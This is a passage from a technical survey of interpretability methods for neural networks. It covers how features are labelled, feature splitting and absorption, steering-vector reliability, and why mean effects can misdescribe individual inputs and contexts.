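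To check this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the 6+9 feature in the model. This had only a weak direct effect on the output, but its indirect effect, through the sum and output features, was enough to change the prediction. They then replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9. Since 9 + 9 = 18, the year should end in 8, and the prediction moved from 1995 to 1998.

This result is much better evidence than a drop in confidence would have been, because damage to almost any important feature might make the model less sure of 1995. The arithmetic account predicted one particular wrong answer, which nobody would have guessed from the label "journal citations".

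Ameisen and colleagues knew that the feature had to do with addition, but their first label for it was slightly wrong. Working from text examples alone, they labelled it as a feature for any sum that ends in 5, because a 5 tended to come next. They corrected the label by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting where the feature fired. The plot is a complete description within that domain because it covers every sum rather than a sample.

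There is also a mathematical reason why a feature that reads the two numbers directly can't detect a sum in general. Before the cut-off that decides whether it fires, its input is a part that depends on the first number, plus a part that depends on the second, plus a constant. Call the total $p(a,b)$. Then

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4)$$

because both sides add up the same parts. If the feature fires on 1+4 and on 2+3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right is positive too. The feature must therefore also fire on 1+3 or 2+4, and neither of those makes 5. The model needs narrower features such as 6+9 first, and can build a general "ends in 5" feature from them at a later step.

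### Several meanings, or one that nobody has recognised?

The 6+9 feature's examples make it look more polysemantic than the "synergy" feature. So perhaps "synergy" and Michael Jordan also have something in common that the researchers missed, such as teamwork.

More generally, whether a feature's inputs seem unrelated depends on the observer as well as the feature. A feature that fires on US presidential elections, the Summer Olympics and the date 29 February would seem to mix politics, sport and the calendar until someone thought of years divisible by four. Here the observer already knows the concept and only has to spot it. But a model trained to predict text may also rely on regularities for which people have no word, and then studying the examples would not help.

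Taken alone, though, people can use this argument to excuse any feature. People also find themes easily, as Bolukbasi's annotators did with random directions, so a theme that someone thinks of after reading the examples is weak evidence. And in a trivial sense every feature has one meaning, since "synergy or Michael Jordan" is a single condition. Researchers can only judge whether a feature has one meaning once they say how fine-grained their concepts are. Zhang and Wang accordingly define a single meaning relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail.

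Several automated measures use the similarity of a feature's examples to determine whether it responds to unrelated things. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), a neuron counts as polysemantic if its example images fall into clusters with diverging meanings. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) describes a score that uses a separate network to convert each activating image into a list of numbers, then averages how similar the lists are. These measures are for images, where features often respond to things that look alike. A text version would almost certainly classify the 6+9 feature as polysemantic, because a table of star positions and a reference to *Polymer* would score low on any general measure of similarity.

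A better test is to write down the suspected rule and use it to predict new cases, choosing ones where the rule and the surface text would lead to different predictions. For the citation, this could mean changing only the volume number, from 36 to 37. The feature should stop activating if it responds to adding 6 and 9, but should stay active if it responds to citations in general. The original passage also contains a natural control, a citation to volume 30 of another journal from 1996, where the last digits to add are 0 and 6. For the "synergy" feature, the teamwork theory predicts activity on "teamwork", "collaboration" and the names of Jordan's teammates, so a lack of activity on all of them would refute it.

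The rule should also predict the feature's effects. A swap to 9+9 should shift the last digit by three in the astronomical table and the cost table, as it did in the citation. Lindsey and colleagues made this swap only in the citation and interpreted the two tables by inspecting the text.

If a single rule keeps predicting a feature's activations and effects in contexts that weren't used to find it, that is strong evidence that the feature has one meaning. Failing to find such a rule is only provisional evidence that the feature has several meanings, because someone may later think of a better rule.

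### Choosing examples by how the model used a feature

Testing rules one by one is slow, and someone has to think of the rule first. Another approach is to look at what the feature did in each example. Achtibat and colleagues did this for image classifiers in 2022 with concept relevance propagation. It extends an older method that starts from the score of the predicted class and passes it backwards through the network as "relevance". Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units below it in proportion to what they contributed:

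$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$, and $z_j$ is the total of all contributions to unit $j$. The 2022 method adds a filter at a chosen layer, so only relevance that passes through selected units continues backwards. The resulting heat map shows where the evidence for one unit lies and how much that evidence contributed.

The usual way to choose example images for a unit is to rank them by its highest activation, $\max_i z_i(x)$. Achtibat and colleagues instead rank them by the unit's highest relevance to a given class, $\max_i R_i(x \mid \theta)$, where $i$ runs over positions in the image and $\theta$ specifies the class and any units selected. An image that strongly activates the unit without affecting the prediction then ranks lower.

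One case began with a photograph of a safe. The heat map highlighted a band across the middle where the picture had a watermark, and filter 361 was among the units most responsible. The examples with the highest activation suggested white strokes, and those with the highest relevance showed white strokes in written characters. A search for other classes that depend on the filter found whistles, mops, screws and can openers, whose pictures carried similar watermarks that the network was using as a clue. But the network also used filter 361 to recognise the whiskers of pumas and the threads of spider webs.

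The filter responds to watermarks and also helps the network recognize pumas. These count as one meaning (thin white lines) or two depending on the level of detail, but the distinction hardly matters for a repair. Someone who knew only about the watermarks might delete the filter and make the network worse at recognizing pumas. The team suggests correcting the filter's influence class by class.

Concept relevance propagation also helped non-experts judge whether a classifier was relying on a black border around the image. In a study with 25 participants per method, those who saw its explanations were right in 89.1% of cases where the classifier relied on the border and 72.6% of cases where it didn't. The next best method, an ordinary heat map, gave 74.9% and 52.6%, and guessing would give 50%. Participants nevertheless rated the concept relevance propagation explanations the least clear.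 Those who saw the least informative method, whose results were close to guessing, reported the highest confidence.

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024), later work from the same institute, examines what causes a unit to activate rather than the unit's effects. It assumes that each real meaning of a neuron has its own circuit feeding it. The method takes the 100 images that activate a neuron most strongly and calculates how much each neuron one layer down contributed to each activation. If the images fall into separate groups by these contributions, the method replaces the neuron with several "virtual" neurons, one per group. A neuron that responded to shaggy dogs and to mazes split neatly in two, as did one that responded to lipstick and wild boar.

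This worked better than grouping the images by the activations of the whole layer, which also reflect things the neuron ignores. For example, one neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon, but layer activations exaggerated the differences between its examples because some contained aeroplanes and others boats. There are two reasons for caution. The main experiments set the clustering algorithm to find two groups, so it would have found two for any neuron. Dreyer and colleagues also judged the results by how similar the CLIP embeddings of the images in each group were, so the evaluation again relies on resemblance.

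*Circuit Insights* applies the idea to transcoder features in language models. Its method, CircuitLens, takes 100 examples from across a feature's activation range and lists the earlier features and attention heads that contributed to each. It measures the overlap between two lists as the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both, then groups similar examples without fixing the number of groups beforehand. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the average number of groups per feature was 1.05 in the first layer, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21.

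One function can produce several groups of examples, as addition did in the case of 6 and 9, so these should not be read as counts of meanings. The examples for one feature in layer 12 fell into several groups, and their activations showed no overall pattern. CircuitLens then hid every token that had not contributed to the activation, which left words such as "the", "this", "former" and "latter", or an earlier mention of the same thing. The feature had one function, which was to respond to references to something already introduced. A feature in layer 21 was unified by its effect on the output. It fired on "on" and on certain verbs, and mainly helped the model write phrases such as "based on" and "the basis of".

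How far back the tracing goes probably matters too. The *Polymer* citation and a plain sum share several arithmetic features, but only the citation involves features about journals. The two might therefore appear to use the same circuit unless the method traces back more than one step.

### Features that are too narrow

Labels can also fail because a feature covers less than its label suggests. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". A true "say 'during'" feature would be active on all twelve, but each feature they found was active on only some of them. Larger transcoders produced narrower features.

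*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an example of feature splitting, in which a feature for punctuation breaks up into features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. If the model's behaviour depends on the general category, no single feature in the dictionary corresponds to the cause. Even if every label is accurate for its own examples, a researcher who finds a "say 'during'" feature in one graph will still be surprised when it is missing from the next.

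Absorption, in which the general feature remains but doesn't respond to some of the specific cases it would be expected to cover, is harder to notice. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles, which have features of their own.

This happens because training penalizes total activation. Take two perpendicular directions of length one, "US city" and "New York", and suppose that a text about New York contains one unit of each. An SAE with a clean feature for each has a total activation of 2 on this text. It could instead tilt the "New York" feature so that it writes both directions, and leave the "US city" feature off. The combined vector has length $\sqrt{1^2+1^2} = \sqrt{2}$, so one feature with an activation of about 1.41 gives the same reconstruction at a lower penalty. The tilt doesn't worsen the reconstruction of other texts, because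 New York is always a US city. *A is for Absorption* (2024) contains a proof that absorption lowers the training loss in this kind of hierarchy, and a toy experiment in which an SAE learned to leave the general feature off when the specific one was active.

Absorption misleads readers of both corpus-wide summaries and single-input explanations. The top examples for the general feature are all US cities, so its label looks right, yet its activation is zero on a prompt about New York. On that prompt, the "New York" feature supplies the information that New York is a US city, but its label doesn't mention this. The graph for the prompt shows only "New York", so a reader may conclude that the model didn't use the fact that New York is a US city.

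A partial remedy is the Matryoshka SAE. Its training requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on its own, then a larger part, and so on, so the early, general features can't leave gaps for later ones to fill. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), this cut a standard measure of absorption on Gemma-2-2B from 0.49 to 0.05 but reduced explained variance by two percentage points. The measure covers features for the first letter of a word, and other kinds of hierarchy may behave differently.

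Researchers who build attribution graphs usually group the fragments of a split feature by hand, as Ameisen and colleagues did with the three "digital" features. They tried several automatic methods, but none covered all the groupings they needed. They acknowledge that grouping by hand is laborious and probably loses information. Manual grouping also makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism carries over to another prompt, because a different subset of the fragments may be active there.

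Grouping by hand also leaves much to the researcher's judgement. A researcher who expects a "Texas" step in a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas can usually find some features to put in it. Lindsey and colleagues limited this by fixing their labels and groups before they measured any interventions. When they replaced the "Texas" group with a "California" group taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This result confirms what the group does as a whole but provides little evidence about what each feature in it does.

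Recent tools automate the grouping. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a system in which a language model sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and leaves out those that seem irrelevant. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) adds a control to the swap test by comparing a swap of the labelled groups with an equally large intervention on features chosen only for their influence. Without this control, the answer might have changed only because the intervention was large and the features were influential.

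*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a chosen set of prompts instead of top corpus examples, which makes it closely related to concept relevance propagation. For each prompt, it records how much every input token contributed to a unit's activation and how much the unit added to each likely output. It treats two units as similar only if both records match. When it sorted units into 16 groups, 0.1% of the pairs within a group had completely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14% to 20% for simpler clustering methods.

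Descriptions made this way depend on the chosen prompts. For a set of questions about athletes, the method would presumably describe the "synergy" feature as responding to Michael Jordan and pushing the model towards "basketball". That label would be right for those questions, but it would leave out the word "synergy", on which the feature fires more strongly.

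## When an average effect describes no single input

To find out what a feature does in general, researchers usually measure its effect on many inputs and take the mean. The mean can be accurate and still not match the feature's effect on any one of those inputs.

### What a mean loses

Let $\Delta(x)$ be the effect of some intervention on input $x$, such as the change in the right answer's logit when researchers switch a feature on. Suppose the inputs fall into groups, where group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the dataset and has a mean effect of $\bar{\Delta}_g$. The mean over the whole dataset is then

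$$\bar{\Delta} = \sum_g p_g\,\bar{\Delta}_g$$

A feature that raises the logit by 1.5 on 60% of inputs and lowers it by 1.0 on the other 40% has a mean effect of $0.6 \times 1.5 + 0.4 \times (-1.0) = +0.5$. The feature does not have an effect of +0.5 on any input, and the mean has the wrong sign for 40% of them.

Very different features can have the same mean. Here are three invented ones:

| Effect on each input | Mean | Mean size, ignoring sign | Standard deviation | Inputs with a negative effect |
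|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 on every input | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| +1.5 on 60%, −1.0 on 40% | +0.5 | 1.3 | 1.22 | 40% |
| +10 on 5%, none on 95% | +0.5 | 0.5 | 2.18 | 0% |

A single-input explanation would agree with the mean only for the feature in the top row. For the middle feature, it would show an effect two or three times as large as the mean, possibly in the opposite direction. For the bottom feature, it would usually show no effect.

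The mean also depends on the mix of inputs. On a dataset with 20/80 proportions, the 60/40 feature would have a mean effect of −0.5, with no change to the model. The mean is negative whenever the first group makes up less than 40% of the inputs. A published mean effect therefore describes the dataset as well as the model, just as the label "song titles" for BERT's neuron 221 partly described the Quora data.

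The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, splits along the same groups:

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_g p_g\,\sigma_g^2 + \sum_g p_g\,(\bar{\Delta}_g - \bar{\Delta})^2$$

The first sum is the variation within the groups, and the second is the variation between them. For the 60/40 feature, all the variance is between the groups, so anyone who finds the right grouping can predict every effect exactly. When the first sum stays large, the groups still contain inputs that behave differently, and the group means, like the overall mean, don't describe individual inputs well.

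### A feature for one word order

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* is an informal forum note whose author ran into this problem twice. One case involved indirect-object identification, a standard test task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Researchers measure how far the logit of "Mary" exceeds that of "John".

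The names can come in two orders. In the prompt above, the recipient comes first, a pattern researchers call ABBA (Mary, John, John, Mary). If the prompt begins "When John and Mary went to the store", the pattern is BABA. The note's author and a collaborator found an SAE feature that seemed quite important for the task when they measured its effect over prompts of both kinds. They then looked at where it was active and saw that it took part only in the BABA prompts.

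If the two orders were equally common, and the feature added 2 logits in one and nothing in the other, its mean effect would be 1 logit. The summary "this feature helps the model find the indirect object" would be too broad unless it added "when the giver's name comes first." Someone who traced an ABBA prompt would not find the feature in the graph and might blame the tracing, even though the error was in the summary.

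The author guessed that the larger circuit they had found for the task was sound, but had not tested this rigorously. The problem with the single feature was fairly easy to spot because researchers build these prompts from templates and already know which order each one uses. It would be harder to spot in ordinary text, which isn't already sorted into groups.

### Steering that works backwards on some inputs

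The note's other case concerned steering with a vector computed from pairs of answers. For each multiple-choice question $x$, researchers append either the answer that shows some behaviour, $y_+$, or the one that doesn't, $y_-$, and record the model's activations $a$ at the answer token. The steering vector is the mean difference over a dataset $D$:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_+,\,y_-)\in D}\bigl[a(x,y_+) - a(x,y_-)\bigr]$$

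Researchers then steer the model with a multiple of $v$, as they would with a feature's direction. On a dataset called "believes-in-gun-rights", the average response rose smoothly with steering strength, but steering lowered the response for a significant fraction of the individual questions.

That dataset is not unusual. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested 40 datasets on two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b. For each question, they tried seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the gap between the two answers' logits. A negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on that question, and the team calls such questions anti-steerable. Every behaviour had some anti-steerable questions, and in several datasets they made up almost half the total. The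 slopes mostly formed a single broad peak where steering worked well, but where it worked badly they more often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero, much like the 60/40 feature.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering vectors on 36 datasets with the same Llama model, computing the vectors from prompts written in seven different ways. The mean effect was positive for all seven, but about a third of all test questions moved in the wrong direction. That share ranged from 3% in some datasets to 50% in others. Where it is 50%, a positive mean doesn't help predict which way a particular question will move.

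These figures count any movement in the wrong direction, however slight, so they don't mean that a third of the answers changed. They also come from multiple-choice questions given to fairly small models, and results may differ for open-ended text.

Tan and colleagues checked whether two factors could explain which questions go wrong: whether the desired answer was marked A or B, and, where it applied, whether it was "Yes" or "No". They had balanced both in the data, so neither should have mattered. But a vector often worked much better towards one letter than the other, and the favoured letter varied between datasets. The two factors explained much of the variance between questions in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others. Steering tended to work well on the same datasets in both models (a rank correlation of 0.77), so the problem isn't peculiar to one network.

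The vector is itself a mean of the differences within many pairs. If half the differences pointed north and the other half pointed east, the vector would point north-east, where no pair points. Braun and colleagues compared each pair's difference with the final vector and found that steering had larger and more reliable effects in datasets where the differences pointed the same way. Steering also worked better where the activations for the two answers were clearly separated along the vector. A longer study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), attributes the failures to using a single straight direction for behaviours that the model often represents in a more complicated way.

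### Global weights between features

Researchers also want to know how features influence one another in general, but an attribution graph gives the strength of each link on only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues looked for weights that would hold across all prompts and ran into another form of the same problem with averages.

In their transcoders, a source feature $s$ can influence a target feature $t$ by three routes. It can write to the model's running state, from which $t$ reads directly. Attention can carry what it wrote to another token, where $t$ reads it. Or it can act through other features. Only the strength of the direct route is the same on every prompt, apart from the source's activation. It depends on a "virtual weight":

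$$V_{st} = \Bigl\langle \sum_{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Bigr\rangle$$

Here $W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell}$ is the vector that $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, the sum runs over the layers from $s$ up to just before $t$, and $W_{\text{enc}}^{t}$ is the direction that $t$ reads. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which measures how closely the two vectors align.

The virtual weight involves no averaging and no data, which is a weakness. Features in superposition are not quite perpendicular, so almost any two overlap a little, and some overlap a lot by accident. This overlap is called interference. Two features may have a large virtual weight yet never be active together, in which case the connection doesn't affect what the model does. When the team listed the strongest connections of a feature for saying the name of a game, many made no obvious sense.

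One remedy is to multiply the weight by a statistic of how the features behave on real text. The *expected residual attribution* is

$$V_{st}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\,a_s\bigr]\,V_{st}$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations and $\mathbf{1}(a_t>0)$ equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. This is the average strength of the direct link over a corpus, counting only the places where the target fires. It is close to what one would get by drawing an attribution graph for every text and averaging them, except that it leaves out whatever attention carries from one token to another. If two features never fire together, the expectation is zero and the accidental connection disappears.

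Weak activations are often polysemantic, so the team prefers a version that gives more weight to places where the target fires strongly, the *target-weighted expected residual attribution*:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

With this ranking, many more of the game feature's connections made sense. Another feature for saying a game's name and one for ultimate frisbee stayed on the list, and many unrelated features dropped off.

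The correction can rank links with tiny weights too high. A link with a virtual weight of only 0.01 scores 0.3 when multiplied by a statistic of 30, so it outranks a link with a weight of 0.5 and a statistic of 0.2, which scores 0.1. The team found many cases in which a link with a tiny weight ended up near the top because its two features often fire together, even though firing together is not the same as one influencing the other.

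Averages misrepresent inhibition even more. Suppose a source feature has a virtual weight of −2 to its target and turns the target off every time it fires. The two are then never active together, so both statistics and the link's score are zero, as they would be for an accidental connection that the model never uses. A weaker inhibitor, which only dampens its target, would get a nonzero score. An attribution graph for a single prompt has a similar weakness, because it includes only features that fired.

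The alternative is to leave the weights alone and study fewer features. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on at least 10 of their 10,000 test sums. Most of the connections between these features were easy to interpret, and together they formed a more general version of the circuit for 36+59. But the result covers only sums, so it would leave out the journal features that worked with the 6+9 feature in the *Polymer* citation.

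### From scores to circuits

A mean effect often serves to decide what goes into a circuit, the small set of connections between a model's parts that does most of the work on a task. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat this as a problem of estimating a global score from local ones. For a connection $e$ and a prompt $x$, they replace the signal along $e$ with the one it would carry on an altered prompt $x'$, and record the change in the output, $S(e,x,x')$. That is a single-input explanation. The global score is its expected value,

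$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,x')}\bigl[S(e,x,x')\bigr]$$

which researchers estimate by averaging over a sample of prompts. They then keep the connections with the highest scores.

Méloux and colleagues computed the exact score of every connection in GPT-2 small on each prompt of the indirect-object task. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. If the scores followed a bell curve, a connection with that much variation would change sign on only about 2% of prompts. The 60/40 feature varies much more, with a standard deviation nearly two and a half times its mean.

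Exact scores take a lot of compute, so most researchers use a gradient-based shortcut called edge attribution patching. With the shortcut, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, which on the same assumption gives the wrong sign on at least 16% of prompts. Some of the apparent variation between inputs is therefore measurement error, and researchers who use only the shortcut can't tell how much.

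The circuits were less stable than the exact scores would suggest. The team drew 100 new samples from the same prompts, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit in each. Averaged over three models and three tasks, two such circuits shared 56% of the connections that appeared in either. The overlap was 79% for new datasets of the same general kind and 80% for paraphrased prompts. The cut-off is a likely reason for this instability. If a connection's score has a spread of half its mean, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the error to about 5%. But where many connections score close to the cut-off, a 5% change in scores changes which ones are included.

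The choice of settings mattered even more. In one task, the model must complete a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. The team tried seven configurations on an instruction-tuned Llama model with a billion parameters. Six of them produced circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts. One of these circuits had 28 connections and another had 10, with only three in common, and the error rate gives no reason to prefer either.

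On the other two tasks, the circuits for this model disagreed with it on at least 69% of prompts, so differences among them may only mean that the search failed. The overlap figure also gives trivial and vital connections equal weight, so the circuits could share their most important connections even when the overlap is low.

#### Averaging over positions

Scores can cancel even within one prompt. Many automatic methods add up a connection's scores over all the tokens. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a connection that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another. Its total is 0, so it ranks below connections with totals of 4 and 2. Adding up scores can also overrate a connection. One that scores 1.5 at both positions ranks above one that scores 2 at one position and 0 at the other, although the second has the stronger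 single effect.

To see how often this happens, the team ranked the connections in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task in different ways. Letting opposite signs cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, compared with 3.9% when only the sample of prompts changed. Ranking by the largest score at any position instead of the total size changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for a different sample of prompts.

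Their own method scores each connection separately at each position. On the year task, it matched the earlier method's accuracy with far fewer connections. For texts of varying length, a language model first divides each prompt into spans by role, such as "subject" or "start year". The method then adds up the scores within each span before averaging over the prompts. The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, so if they had been "giver" and "recipient", the ABBA and BABA prompts would have needed separate analyses, which would have exposed the word-order feature immediately.

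### Other ways to combine local scores

People who explain models of tabular data met these problems earlier. Their tools give each input variable a score for each prediction and rank the variables by the mean size of their scores, ignoring sign. This keeps positive and negative scores from cancelling, but it hides whether a variable raises or lowers predictions and whether a few inputs account for most of its mean. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) examines a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by mean size but were among the three most important variables for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean but were in the top three for 34%.

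TCAV, a method for image classifiers, instead keeps the sign of each effect and ignores its size. Researchers collect pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and find the direction $v_C$ in the model's activations that separates these pictures from others. For each image, they calculate whether a small step in that direction would raise the score of a class. The TCAV score is the share of images for which it would, so an effect that is positive on every image scores 1 whether it is tiny or huge.

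Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, tested TCAV on a network that tells horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green at random, and the network classified them almost perfectly by orientation alone. TCAV still gave colour a significant score in two of the network's three layers. Colour had smaller effects than orientation, but TCAV averaged the signs of the effects, so its scores did not reflect the difference in size.

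Their replacement combines the concept direction with integrated gradients, a method that adds up small effects along a path from a baseline $a'$ to the actual activations $a$. In one simple version, the baseline is the same activations with some of the concept removed, $a' = a - \lambda v_C$, and the score for class $k$ becomes

$$h_k(a) - h_k(a')$$

where $h_k$ is the network's output for that class. This keeps the size of the effect, and colour now scored close to zero. Orientation scored about +50% on vertical bars and −50% on horizontal ones. Over equal numbers of both, those scores would also average zero, so someone using the better score still has to choose which images to average.

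For real basketball photographs, TCAV gave perceived race and gender scores of 0.91 and 0.85, which look alarming. The new method's scores for both were indistinguishable from those of directions trained on shuffled labels. Schrouff and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the network is unbiased.

#### Breadth and peak

*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) offers a way to choose between widespread effects and concentrated ones. The method changes one fact in a language model, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and compares the attribution graphs before and after to find features whose role has changed. In a test on 24 such edits, the top 5% of features that had appeared raised the new answer's logit by 10.0, while an equal number chosen by their influence in the graph raised it by 5.9. The method was no better than the influence ranking at suppressing the old answer.

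A graph from one prompt is noisy, so the software includes a tool that pools several phrasings of the same fact. It gives feature $i$ a score $\Phi_i(p)$ on each phrasing $p$, scaled by that prompt's median, and drops any feature whose activation rises in some places and falls in others. It then combines the $m$ scores of each remaining feature with a power mean:

$$M_i = \Bigl(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{p}\Phi_i(p)^{\rho}\Bigr)^{1/\rho}$$

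Setting $\rho = \tfrac{1}{2}$ gives a ranking called "breadth", and $\rho = 2$ gives one called "peak". Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings, and another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest. Both have an ordinary mean of 1. Their breadth scores are 1 and 0.25, and their peak scores are 1 and 2, so the order reverses. Breadth is suited to finding features that carry a fact however it is worded, and peak to finding features that matter for some particular wording.

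Friedman and Song have released this tool without evaluating it, and two of its choices are worth testing. Dropping inconsistent features gives a cleaner list, but features that move both ways may be the ones most in need of an explanation. The tool could list them separately with no extra effort. Favoring breadth can also promote features that are side effects of the method. One feature ranked among the top 15 for 12 of 25 edits, mostly to unrelated facts, and seems to respond to the editing itself, so it would probably recur across phrasings too.

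### What to report beside a mean

Schrouff and colleagues tested how much a summary helps people predict individual cases. They asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether a classifier would label each of 40 images a zebra. Participants with no explanation were right 69% of the time. Those who saw how much each concept mattered for zebras in general were right 65% of the time, and those who also saw the scores for the specific image were right 82% of the time. The team notes that the task favoured local explanations because it concerned single images, many of them deliberately awkward. The task is still a fair model of the situation where someone reads a feature's average effect and wants to know what the feature will do on the next prompt.

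The forum note recommends reporting the variance beside the mean. The share of inputs whose effect has the opposite sign to the mean is just as easy to compute and easier to understand. A histogram will show whether the effects form two clusters, which a standard deviation can't. For a feature, it also helps to give the share of inputs on which it fired and its mean effect on those inputs alone, which would have flagged the word-order feature. Okeson and colleagues suggest the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which shows effects on a sizeable minority of inputs without letting one outlier dominate.

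Researchers should report the standard deviation, which measures how much a feature's effect varies across inputs. The standard error can't replace it, because it measures how precisely they know the mean and shrinks as they add data, even though the variation between inputs remains. With a million prompts, they would know the 60/40 feature's mean effect to about a thousandth of a logit, but that mean would still not match the effect on any prompt.

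If the inputs fall into known groups, the report should give each group's mean and size so readers can recalculate the overall mean for their own mix of inputs. Looking for groups afterwards is riskier. The forum author warns that trying different splits until the variance falls amounts to fishing for a result. A reasonable safeguard is to find the split on half the data and test it on the other half.

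Méloux and colleagues recommend publishing the average overlap between circuits from resampled data, the settings used, and the results of changing those settings. They also advise varying the strength of the intervention. When they disrupted prompts with random noise in small GPT-2, the overlap between circuits varied most at a noise level of about 0.2, so a circuit found at that level alone would be a poor guide to the others.

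## When the same feature does different things in different contexts

To complete the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", a model has to compute 4 + 5 = 9 without outputting "9". Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly outputs 27. Lindsey and colleagues traced this answer and found that the features for "4 + 5" had two effects with opposite signs. By default, these features make the model more likely to output "9". If other features indicate that the expression has a further step, the "4 + 5" features also feed a circuit that uses 9 as an intermediate result.

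The label "4 + 5" is correct both on this prompt and on the bare sum, but the features have different effects. On the bare sum they promote the right answer, while here they promote a wrong answer and also help to compute the right one. The 6+9 feature behind the journal citation didn't raise this problem, because there the model had to output the result of the addition. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model generally reuses its arithmetic features this way, with separate "expression type" features favouring one circuit over another. A single graph is weak evidence for a general strategy, but it does show how a feature with the same meaning can have different effects in different contexts.

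### Why a fixed change has varying results

Suppose feature $j$ has activation $a_j(c)$ in context $c$ and decoder direction $d_j$. Ablating it changes the model's state by

$$-a_j(c)\,d_j$$

A feature changes the model's internal state in the same direction in every context, and only the size of the change varies. Any other variation in the feature's effect comes from the layers that process the changed state.

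In an invented example, a feature for Paris adds 1 to the input of two later neurons, one that promotes "France" and one that promotes "French". Each neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. In a prompt about where Paris is, the rest of the text adds 2 to the "France" neuron's input and −3 to the "French" neuron's. Removing the feature lowers the "France" neuron's output from 3 to 2 and leaves the "French" neuron's at zero. In a prompt about what Parisians speak, the rest of the text adds −3 to the "France" neuron's input and 2 to the "French" neuron's, so removing the feature lowers only the "French" neuron's output. Attention adds to the variation because a change at one token can alter how much later tokens draw on that token. Normalisation also adds to it by rescaling each state by its overall size.

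Image generators show this unusually clearly because the same network runs several times on one picture. A diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into an image over a number of denoising steps. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traced a version of FLUX.1 that takes four steps. Suppressing the "cat" features in the part of the network that handles the text prompt removed the cat from 72.2% of images when done in the first two steps, but from none when done in the last two, although the features and their label were the same. By the last step, the text's share of the attribution had fallen from 89.9% to 5.4%, and almost all the rest came from the half-finished image.

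A feature's effect can also depend on which other features are active. The same team found a feature that fires on "dog" and inhibits features for cats. Reversing it on dog prompts produced no cats in 36 images, and suppressing the dog features alone produced one. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 13 of the 36, even though the team suppressed the dog features less strongly in that test. Someone who tested the inhibiting feature only by itself would have concluded that it does nothing.

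### Measuring the spread of a feature's effects

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how much such effects vary in a language model. They removed the same SAE feature in many contexts and recorded how the logits of the whole vocabulary changed each time:

$$\Delta_j(c) = \phi_c\bigl(\hat{x}_c - a_j(c)\,d_j\bigr) - \phi_c\bigl(\hat{x}_c\bigr)$$

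Here $\hat{x}_c$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the model's state in context $c$, and $\phi_c$ runs the remaining layers on that prompt and returns the logits. A positive entry in $\Delta_j(c)$ means that a token's logit rises when the feature is removed, so the feature had been lowering it. Both terms start from the reconstruction instead of the model's true state, because otherwise every measured effect would include the SAE's reconstruction error. As a result, the measurements describe a model running on slightly wrong activations.

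Each context yields one list of logit changes, which is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. The points for one feature form a cloud, and the team calls its method for classifying these clouds feature-effect geometry analysis (FEGA). To separate direction from size, FEGA first scales every effect to length one, giving $v_1, \dots, v_n$ for $n$ contexts. It then averages the similarity of all pairs:

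$$C_j = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} \langle v_i, v_k \rangle$$

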